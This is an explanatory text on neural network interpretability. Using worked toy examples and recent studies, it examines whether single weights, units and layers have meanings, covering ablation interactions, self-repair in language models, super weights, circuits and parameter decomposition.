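The first claim is false of the quiz network. Tom had no tutoring, so w₂ and w₄ multiply zero. Unit B is inactive for him, so w₆ also multiplies zero. Changing w₃ from −1 to −0.5 would make no difference either, because the sum in B would still be negative. Tom's prediction is w₅ × w₁ = 2 × 1 = 2, so two of the six weights account for all of it. All six weights affect Mira's prediction.

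A defender of the premise could say that an inactive unit contributes by being inactive. This is partly right, because the prediction for Tom would fall from 2 to 1 if w₃ were 1 instead of −1. But w₃ matters to Tom's result only in that it must not be positive. In this weaker sense, the premise is also true of much simpler models. The first test in the decision tree for quiz marks, "more than two hours of revision", matters to every pupil because a different threshold would change how the tree treats some of them. Nobody concludes from this that the test has no meaning.

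ReLU units are often inactive, so in many networks a large share of the weights has no effect on the output for a given input. The premise is closer to the truth for networks that use the sigmoid function, whose output is never exactly zero. Even in those networks, a weight contributes nothing when its input is zero, as the weights for eggs in Network B illustrate. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that many weights contribute to each judgement and that each weight helps to encode many propositions.

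### Does changing one weight change what the others contribute?

In the quiz network, unit A contributes 5 to Mira's prediction and unit B contributes −1. Raising w₅ from 2 to 3 raises A's contribution to 7.5 and leaves B's at −1. Changing w₁ alters what w₅ multiplies, but it doesn't affect B either. So in a network with one hidden layer and a simple sum at the end, each weight interacts only with the other weights of its own unit.

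A second hidden layer changes this. Suppose a new unit C takes its input from A and B, with

C = max(0, A − B − 1).

Mira's values for A and B are 2.5 and 1, so C is 0.5. Without A, C would be 0, so A contributes 0.5. Lowering w₄, one of the weights into B, from 3 to 2 reduces B to 0 and raises C to 1.5. Without A, C would still be 0, so A now contributes 1.5. The change inside B has tripled A's contribution to C, although A's value is still 2.5.

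The same change has no effect for Tom, because w₄ multiplies his hours of tutoring, which are zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it has no effect for anyone. The second premise is therefore true of some weights on some inputs. A change can spread a long way in a deep network, but this doesn't establish how far changes usually spread or how large their effects are. Simon asked the same question about the rooms in his building. Ablation experiments measure these effects in trained networks.

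### Does a part need a stable contribution?

One reason to accept the third premise is a more general suspicion that a number which depends on everything can't mean anything in particular. Fourier analysis is a good test of that suspicion. It rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and each coefficient gives the size of one wave. Suppose that the temperature in a room is 19, 23, 18 and 24 degrees at four successive hours. The average is 21. The fastest wave goes down and up from each reading to the next, and its coefficient is

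(19 − 23 + 18 − 24) / 4 = −2.5.

This coefficient depends on every reading, and raising any one of them by four degrees would change it by 1. It still has an exact meaning, which is that the temperature alternates between about 2.5 degrees below the average and 2.5 degrees above it.

This doesn't refute the third premise, however, because a Fourier coefficient does make a stable contribution. It adds the same wave to the signal whatever the other coefficients are. An amplifier that triples its input is a better counterexample. It adds 4 volts to a 2-volt signal and 20 volts to a 10-volt signal, so its contribution depends on what comes before it, yet an engineer can say exactly what it does. The same goes for the digit 7, which contributes seven, seventy or seven hundred to a number depending on its position. In both cases the contribution varies by a rule that people can state without describing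 the rest of the circuit or number.

A stable rule is too weak a test, though, because every weight has one. In the quiz network, w₁ multiplies hours of revision by 1 and adds the result to the sum in unit A, and it would do so whatever the other weights were. That description is correct but almost uninformative, like the description of a component as "a mathematical function", which Gauderis and colleagues reject as trivial. The amplifier's rule is informative because its input and output are both voltages, and engineers know what a voltage is. The input to w₁ is hours of revision, but its output is a share of a sum that has no name.

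The product w₁w₅ has a clearer meaning, because it connects hours of revision directly to marks. So two weights can have a clear meaning together even when at least one of them has none alone. The most important gap in the argument against parts is that all three premises might be true of single weights but false of some other way of dividing the network.

A combination can also be smaller than a unit. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the one for cats' heads, car bodies and bees. *DUNE* (2026) divides the weights and bias of such a neuron among several "concept subunits", whose values always add up to the original neuron's sum:

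a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K = a.

In the quiz network, the sum in unit B for Mira is 1. Someone could split it into a revision subunit with the value −2 and a tutoring subunit with the value 3, but they would have to add the two values before applying the ReLU. Applying it to each value separately would give 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 1.

Any such split, even a random one, preserves the sum exactly, so this does not show that the subunits mean anything. *DUNE* therefore tests meaning separately, by checking whether the inputs that activate a subunit most strongly resemble one another, and whether inputs that contain the concept activate it. Other researchers split a network's weights into parameter components, which are vectors that add up to the original weights, to look for meaningful combinations that can extend across many units.

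### Hidden units and ordinary variables

Søgaard, who distinguished the two kinds of opacity, doubts that hidden units pose a special problem, though critics complain that nobody has given them a meaning. He points out that scientists often introduce variables that stand for combinations of other variables. Mass is density multiplied by volume, and momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. Nobody finds momentum obscure just because mass is itself a product. A small decision tree would also stay easy to read if one of its tests concerned mass. He adds that people usually regard clustering methods as transparent, although the groups they find need not match any existing category.

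Søgaard attributes the reader's difficulty to size. A 50-word film review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can easily see that the positive words outweigh the negative. A person can still manage a 100-word review with eight positive words and four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the relevant words eventually become too many to hold in mind, even though the model adds them up in the same simple way. Søgaard offers the bold hypothesis, which he does not claim to have proved, that no small model is opaque in how it gets from inputs to outputs.

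The quiz network fits this hypothesis, but in Lipton's terms it is simulatable without being decomposable. A naive Bayes filter with a million words is decomposable but not simulatable. Size can explain why people have trouble following large networks, but it doesn't determine whether the parts of those networks have meanings.

Physicists can measure an object's mass without knowing its density or volume, and mass also appears in the formulas for force and energy. Unit A, by contrast, appears in only one network, and nobody has another way to measure it. It would be much more like mass if its values closely matched evidence from outside the network, such as pupils' scores on a separate test of preparation.

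### Meaning about the world and a role in the model

The "meaning" of unit A could refer to what A computes in the network or to what it measures about pupils. Researchers can establish from the weights that A adds the hours of revision to half the hours of tutoring, and that each unit of the total adds two marks. To show that A measures how well prepared a pupil is, they need evidence about pupils. People arguing about whether parts have meanings often switch between these two senses.

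Duede's argument is about what networks represent in the world. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, goes further, arguing that the usual practice of applying general-purpose networks doesn't qualify as scientific representation at all. Demanding accounts of representation require scientists to do interpretive work to connect a model with its target, and users of general-purpose networks typically don't do it. Less demanding accounts require only that people can use the model to draw conclusions about the target. Networks do better by that standard, but Kieval worries that it becomes trivial when applied to them. He proposes building theoretical knowledge of the subject into the network's architecture.

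If Kieval is right, a weight in a general-purpose network may represent nothing because the whole network represents nothing, not because the weights were trained jointly. The weight could still have a role in the network.

For instance, in the model trained on examples P and Q, the second weight, −0.75, cancels the 0.6 that the first weight adds to the prediction for Q. This second weight need not stand for anything in the world, but its function is easy to state.

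Describing that role requires mentioning the other weight, so the description doesn't meet the strict standard of semantic decomposability. The same was true of the regression coefficient for vaccination. Role descriptions are still useful as long as each one mentions only a few other parts. The description of the −0.75 weight needs to mention only one. For a weight in the middle of a large language model, the number might be five or fifty thousand, and researchers can find out only by experimenting on the network.

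## What removing or changing one part shows

Researchers remove two parts of a trained network, first separately and then together, to find out how much each part's contribution depends on the other. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, they can describe what each part contributes without mentioning the other. Otherwise, the difference measures how much the two contributions depend on each other.

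### One removal and two

A part's ablation effect on a given input is the output of the intact network minus the output without the part:

E(a) = f(intact) − f(without a).

The interaction of two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

I(a, b) = E(a and b) − E(a) − E(b).

In the quiz network, removing unit A lowers Mira's prediction from 4 to −1, an effect of 5. Removing B raises it to 5, an effect of −1. Removing both lowers it to 0, an effect of 4. This equals the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is zero. A and B do interact in their effect on the extra unit C, which computes max(0, A − B − 1). Removing A lowers C by 0.5, removing B raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 0.5. The interaction is 0.5 − (0.5 − 1) = 1.

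Three simple functions show the main possibilities. In each, a and b both equal 1, and ablation sets them to zero.

| Output | Effect of a | Effect of b | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With max(a, b), either part can stand in for the other, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. With a × b, removing either part lowers the output from 1 to 0. This shows that both parts matter, but crediting each with 1 gives a total of 2, when the actual output is 1.

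Testing pairs may not be enough either. If the output is max(a, b, c) and all three parts equal 1, removing any two has no effect. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network. A network with 2,306 parts has about 2.7 million pairs alone.

Researchers can set a part's output to zero or to its average, or they can use resample ablation, which replaces the output with one the same part produced for a different input.

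### Neurons that respond to several things

A single ablation is hard to interpret if the part has several functions, as the neuron that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees seems to. Freiesleben and colleagues cite studies in which changing units associated with a concept generally did not change the network's predictions as expected. Superposition is one possible reason.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, without a ReLU, and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

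- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bee: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures each feature by the distance along its arrow and then applies a ReLU. For a picture of a cat, the distances are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the picture contains a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer detects both at half strength. If it contains all three, the activations cancel out and the next layer detects nothing. This is called interference, and it means superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

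Suppose a researcher sets the first neuron to zero. The network can no longer detect cats, and the signals for cars and bees also fall, from 1 to 0.75. Someone who tested only pictures of cats might call this the cat neuron and miss its other effects. Setting the second neuron to zero instead doesn't affect the signal for cats, but a picture of a car then gives 0.25 for both "car" and "bee", so the network can't tell the two apart.

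These results are evidence against treating neurons as the units of explanation. Directions work better because each has a single meaning, but they are not fully independent. The cat direction happens to coincide with the first neuron, so removing that direction weakens the signals for cars and bees as much as removing the neuron does.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The network converts the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Because the outputs are added, researchers can calculate how much one layer contributes directly to a token's logit, which they call the layer's direct effect. They measure its total effect by ablating the layer, which also captures any changes in how later layers behave.

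McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of replacing a layer's output in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with the same layer's outputs for other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm later layers that rely on it.

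One reason was that another attention layer contributed more after the ablation. In the examples shown, this was layer 20, which contributed more when an earlier attention layer was removed. The other reason was that the late MLP layers, the transformer's ordinary hidden layers, compensated too. They often lower the score of the leading token, but they lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was removed.

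*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of the second mechanism. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part subtracts 0.7 of whatever the early part added. Together they contribute 0.3. Removing the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing the later part raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is 0.7, which is also the amount by which removing the early part alone understates its direct effect.

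In the Chinchilla model's middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the attention layer explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour.

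This is clear evidence of redundancy and interaction, so a small ablation effect does not show that a layer is unimportant. But the same experiments give some support to studying parts separately. Only one attention layer compensated, and the direct effects of the others hardly changed. A description of one layer might therefore need to mention only a few others.

Rushing and Nanda tested smaller parts on more varied text. They removed individual attention heads from several families of models, using a million tokens of general text for the Pythia models. Their measure is

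self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the network overcompensated and gave the correct answer a higher score without the head.

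Some of this compensation comes from rescaling, not from a backup part. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream is (8, 6), which has length 10, and the logit is the first number after division, 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0) leaves (6, 6), with length 8.49. The logit falls to 0.71 instead of 0.6, because the stream is now divided by 8.49 rather than 10. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling made up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Zero ablation can distort the size of the stream particularly badly, so they suggest avoiding it or keeping the divisor fixed.

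Individual neurons accounted for some of the rest. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of the cases examined, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But which neurons helped depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest. Researchers therefore can't add one fixed backup neuron to the description of each head.

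As the late MLP layers show, later parts can partly cancel the output of earlier ones even in an undamaged network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a more widespread form of this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, where layers often reverse part of what the layer just before them added. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 orthogonal and −1 opposite. If two outputs have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

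Layers further apart didn't show this pattern. Interventions also showed that a layer corrected more when the layer before it contributed more strongly. In checkpoints from the training of the OLMo models, the pattern was absent early on and then strengthened, so it comes from training and not just from the architecture. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern can't be the only cause of self-repair. But it makes a layer's output harder to explain in isolation, because the next layer may immediately remove some of it.

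### Single weights that ruin a language model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single one of Llama-7B's billions of weights to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on text from Wikipedia rose from 5.7 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between six equally likely tokens.

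Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Size was a poor guide to importance, as we might expect, since a network's weights can often be rescaled without changing its output. Yu and colleagues found one to six of these "super weights" in each of the models they list.

The weight works partly by creating an enormous activation. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already large, and the result stays in the residual stream through the remaining layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Restoring this activation while leaving the weight at zero raised accuracy to about 50%, recovering some 42% of the lost accuracy.

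Without the weight, the model gave much more probability to common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9%. This ablation shows that the weight is essential, but it doesn't establish that the weight stores the fact that winters are cold. Similarly, disconnecting a car's battery stops the radio, the lights and the starter motor, which shows that they depend on the battery without showing what the battery does. Researchers learned about the weight's role by tracing the activation it produces.

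Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five they removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had published, and in the other five they removed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix. The table gives some of their accuracy results on science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

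| Model | Weights removed | How they were chosen | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published list | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published list | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published list | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Largest | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Largest | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The published weights proved critical in all five models. OLMo-7B could still recognise the right answer to most questions, but its perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000, which means it could no longer predict ordinary text. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they chose which weights to remove from the unaffected models by size, and Yu and colleagues had already found that removing thousands of large weights does little harm. The five unaffected models may have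 super weights that the test missed.

To test whether training only the most important weights would work, they trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's largest weights and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so this experiment is mostly about large weights in general. The result still suggests that some weights can't usefully change unless others change with them.

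Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, may depend less on single weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports removing candidate super weights from several of these models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. The weights responsible were in three subnetworks that other researchers had already identified as critical in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. That paper finds that models of this kind depend heavily on a very small number of "super experts". Wesel's test was small and informal, but it suggests that how much a network relies on one weight depends on its design and training.

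### Adding up the effects of parts

Redundancy and interaction could make it hopeless to predict what happens when many parts are missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested whether a simple sum could do it. They call the task component attribution. Like datamodels, which predict a model's output from the training examples it saw, their method fits a linear formula to many trials:

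output ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if part i is intact and 0 if it is ablated.

The output here was the image classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Each part had a fixed weight wᵢ for a given image, so the formula allowed for no interactions. Shah and colleagues applied it to three classifiers:

| Classifier | Parts | Number of parts | Share ablated in each trial | Trials |
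|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Filters | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | Filters | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | Rows of weight matrices | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

A filter is a small group of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. After fitting the formula, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of parts and compared the actual outputs with the formula's predictions. The two correlated strongly in all three classifiers, even when the share of parts removed differed from the share used for fitting. The formula also predicted the outputs better than adding up the effects of removing each part alone.

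This is among the best evidence for analysing parts separately. Adding up the parts' separate contributions predicted much of the effect of removing hundreds or thousands of them, even though interactions between the parts could have made the prediction fail. Shah and colleagues also used the contributions to choose which parts to remove in order to correct mistakes or make a classifier "forget" a class, without further training.

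But the contributions are averages over trials in which other parts were also missing, so the method does not show that parts work independently. Suppose two parts, a and b, are each missing in 10% of trials, independently of each other. If the output is max(a, b), removing a lowers it only when b is also missing, so a's weight is 0.1. If the output is a × b, removing a lowers it only when b is present, so a's weight is 0.9. If each part were missing in half the trials, a's weight would be 0.5 in both cases and could not distinguish redundancy from mutual dependence.

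Random removals are also unlikely to remove both a part and its backup. If 5% of parts are missing, two specific parts are missing together in only about one trial in 400. A sum of the parts' effects could therefore predict most random ablations well and still fail badly when someone deliberately removes both. Bushnaq and colleagues, who divide weights into parameter components, make their test harder by also choosing combinations of ablations to do as much damage as possible.

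Shah and colleagues point out that ablating a part is not the same as removing it from the calculation. The remaining parts receive unusual activations and respond to them, so the formula predicts how a damaged network behaves. The weights also apply to one image at a time. A large weight for a photograph of a dog shows that a filter matters to that prediction, but not whether it responds to fur, grass or something with no simple name.

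### Several circuits for one network

Many researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons and connections that produces the behaviour they want to explain. A network with redundant parts may have more than one such circuit. For example, if the output is max(a, b) and the two parts that compute a and b always produce the same value, a circuit containing either part alone gives every answer correctly.

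Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. People can describe at least two ways to compute it:

- check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1
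- check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues examined every possible circuit in this network and found many that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. They also found several valid ways to interpret the neurons in a given circuit.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with the two procedures and looking for each one inside the network. To test for a procedure, they copied an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the value represents a step in the procedure, the output should change in the way the procedure implies. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

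A neuron that adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can be given conflicting labels. Its value is 0, 1 or 2. If researchers count any value above 0.5 as "yes", then "yes" means that at least one input is 1. If they set the limit at 1.5, it means that both are. The label also has to fit the later neurons, which rules out some choices, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one interpretation could remain.

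These results count against assuming that a successful explanation of a circuit is the only correct one, but they don't show that every explanation is wrong. If two circuits can each compute XOR, the network may contain both, and a fuller explanation could describe the redundancy. Researchers could test this by removing each circuit from the intact network, and then both together. Running a circuit alone shows only that it is sufficient to compute XOR.

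More detailed labels may also resolve some conflicts. Méloux and colleagues considered only labels with two values, but the neuron that adds two inputs counts how many of them are 1, which is consistent with both of the yes-or-no labels. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control what a network does. But finding out which procedure the network actually uses requires stricter tests than the ones that both XOR procedures passed.

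## Splitting a finished network's weights into components

Many interpretability researchers accept the argument against explaining single weights, but reply that a trained network has other parts, which don't correspond to its weights, neurons or layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be spread across many neurons in several layers, and each may also help store other facts. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements the fact. The vector has one entry for every weight in the network, so it can make up a small part of many weights, while other vectors make up the rest.

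### Decomposing activations

Until recently, most attempts to find such parts started from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. In the layer with two neurons that represents cats, cars and bees by directions 120 degrees apart, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) mean little if we read them neuron by neuron. A good sparse autoencoder would learn the three directions and turn these activations into 1 for the car direction and 0 for the other two.

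A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It has many more hidden units than the layer, but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers study the transcoder in place of the layer because its units tend to be easier to interpret. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also contribute to later layers.

These methods have found many features that make sense to people, but the features depend on how many directions or units the researcher allows. Allowing more often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones, a problem known as feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate unit for every training example. Braun and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with significant errors and don't explain why the directions are arranged as they are.

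These methods also don't explain the weights. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own research, compares them to watching a program's variables without reading its source code. A transcoder does describe a calculation, but it has its own weights and a different architecture, so it may compute the layer's outputs differently. Someone trying to change a behaviour still wouldn't know which of the original weights to edit.

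### Rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. The weights into a layer form a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input. In the quiz network, the row for unit A is (1, 0.5) and the row for unit B is (−1, 3). One way to divide this matrix is

[1, 0.5; −1, 3] = [1, 0; −1, 0] + [0, 0.5; 0, 3].

The first matrix on the right adds the hours of revision to A's sum and subtracts them from B's. The second handles tutoring. Mira had two hours of revision and one of tutoring, so the revision matrix gives (2, −2) and the tutoring matrix gives (0.5, 3). These add up to (2.5, 1), the same sums as before. Tom had no tutoring, so deleting the tutoring matrix does not change his sums.

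Both pieces are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix measures how far the input lies along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The revision piece reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, −1). In general, the decomposition has the form

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of pieces that can add up to it, but using more may help. For example, the matrix that writes cats, cars and bees into two neurons has rank two. Splitting it by neuron gives two pieces, and a picture of a car needs both because the car direction involves both neurons. Splitting it by feature gives three pieces, but a picture of a car needs only one. Parameter decomposition can deal with superposition by splitting matrices by feature in this way.

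Each rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix. A mechanism that spans several matrices needs several pieces, which researchers can group into one parameter component.

### Choosing among the possible splits

Bushnaq and colleagues narrow down the possibilities by looking for components that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
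- Removing the components an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey explained why the components have to be simple. Otherwise researchers could treat the whole network as one component. It would match the network's weights exactly, and every input would need only one component, but researchers would have learned nothing.

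The words "in any combination" make the third requirement strict. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both count as needed.

This requirement resembles functional decomposability but is weaker. It limits the effects of components that an input doesn't need, but the needed components can still depend heavily on one another.

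### The identity matrix

The 2 by 2 identity matrix returns its input unchanged, and it shows how the best split depends on the data. One way to divide it is along the axes:

[1, 0; 0, 1] = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 0, 1].

Another is along the diagonals:

[1, 0; 0, 1] = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] + [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

Both sums are exact, and both use two rank-one pieces. They differ in how many pieces a given input needs.

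| Input | Split along the axes | Split along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | one piece | two pieces: (1.5, 1.5) + (1.5, −1.5) |
| (0, 2) | one piece | two pieces: (1, 1) + (−1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | two pieces: (2, 0) + (0, 2) | one piece |
| (3, 1) | two pieces: (3, 0) + (0, 1) | two pieces: (2, 2) + (1, −1) |

The better split is along whichever directions most inputs lie on, the axes or the diagonals. If the inputs point in all directions, nearly all of them need two pieces whichever split we choose, so it makes more sense to treat the matrix as a single component of rank two.

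The components therefore depend on both the weights and the inputs the network processes, which need not be its training examples. Two networks with identical weights would have the same components if they processed the same inputs. This is compatible with Søgaard's point that two networks with identical weights have the same explanation, whatever their training history.

The identity matrix also shows why the third requirement has to be strict. Suppose the inputs lie along the two axes and along the diagonal through (1, 1). Someone could add two pieces to the axis pieces, D = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and −D, and the four would still sum to the identity matrix. Every input would seem to need only one piece, an axis piece for (3, 0) or (0, 2) and D for (2, 2). If we remove all the other pieces at once, the outputs are correct. But if we remove −D and leave D in for the input (3, 0), the output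 becomes (4.5, 1.5), so we have to test different combinations of removals to detect the problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme version, with a made-up component for every training example. Each component would give the right output for its own example, and together they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

### The first two methods

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. The method starts with random components and trains them while the original network stays fixed. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output, and keeps only the components with the highest estimates. It then runs the network with only those components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Two more terms in the loss penalise high-rank components and any difference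 between the sum of the components and the original weights.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with only small errors.

But the method was impractical for larger networks. Every component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 67 million parameters would contain 670 billion numbers. The results were also sensitive to the settings researchers chose, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) acknowledges. And a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removal. For example, if an output is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 3, the gradient for a is zero, but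 removing a by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The stochastic method saves memory by using rank-one pieces. A piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. The method also replaces the gradient estimates with actual removals. A small network is trained to predict the causal importance of each piece for each input, a number g between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be left intact, shrunk or removed. The goal of training is to make the importances as low as possible without letting these random removals change the output.

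In one test, the method had 20 pieces available to decompose a toy model that stored five features in two neurons. According to Goodfire, five of the pieces came to represent one feature each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. When researchers added an identity matrix to the model, the method used the minimum number of pieces needed to represent that matrix. It also decomposed three-layer networks that the earlier method could not reliably decompose. But the researchers already knew the mechanisms of all these models.

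*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the stochastic method to transformers. It also describes an alternative, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in parameter space that can reproduce the gradients for individual examples rather than the weights.

### Choosing removals that do the most damage

Random removals can miss serious faults. Suppose we judge 100 pieces unneeded for an input, but half of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged. If we multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.3. But if we remove only the pieces that subtract, the output rises by 5.

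Bushnaq and colleagues found that in decompositions trained only with random removals of pieces, some combinations of removals made the outputs worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for harmful combinations during training and adjusts the pieces to withstand them.

An unrestricted search would be too strict a test, though. Circuits in superposition interfere with one another slightly, even when the network isn't really using them. As with the 100 pieces, a search could combine this harmless interference into a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the search reuse the same choices across many inputs, so it can't tailor them to the interference on any single input. They don't know how resistant a decomposition should be to such attacks.

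The 2026 method also repairs a problem with simplicity. Even a rank-one piece can mix two unrelated calculations if they happen at different times, and some pieces in earlier decompositions seemed to do this. The existing penalty did not discourage it, because each input needed one piece whether or not the calculations were separate. The new penalty multiplies the number of times that inputs need a piece by a logarithm of that number. If 500 tokens out of 1,000 need one piece, the cost is

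500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484.

If two separate pieces serve 250 tokens each, the cost is

2 × 250 × log₂ 251 ≈ 3,986.

Splitting the piece now results in a penalty about 11% lower. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to encourage simplicity, and they say researchers still lack a principled measure of how simple a component is.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on general text. They split 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, to process each token.

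They then measured how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. In the table, the leftover is the small difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. The perplexities follow from the losses they report. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
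|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed at random | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8% |

With about 2% of its pieces, the model still made reasonable predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything in a network takes part in every output. But its performance dropped by the equivalent of 88% of its training. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so this figure makes the damage look worse than the perplexity does, but the supposedly unneeded pieces must still have contributed something.

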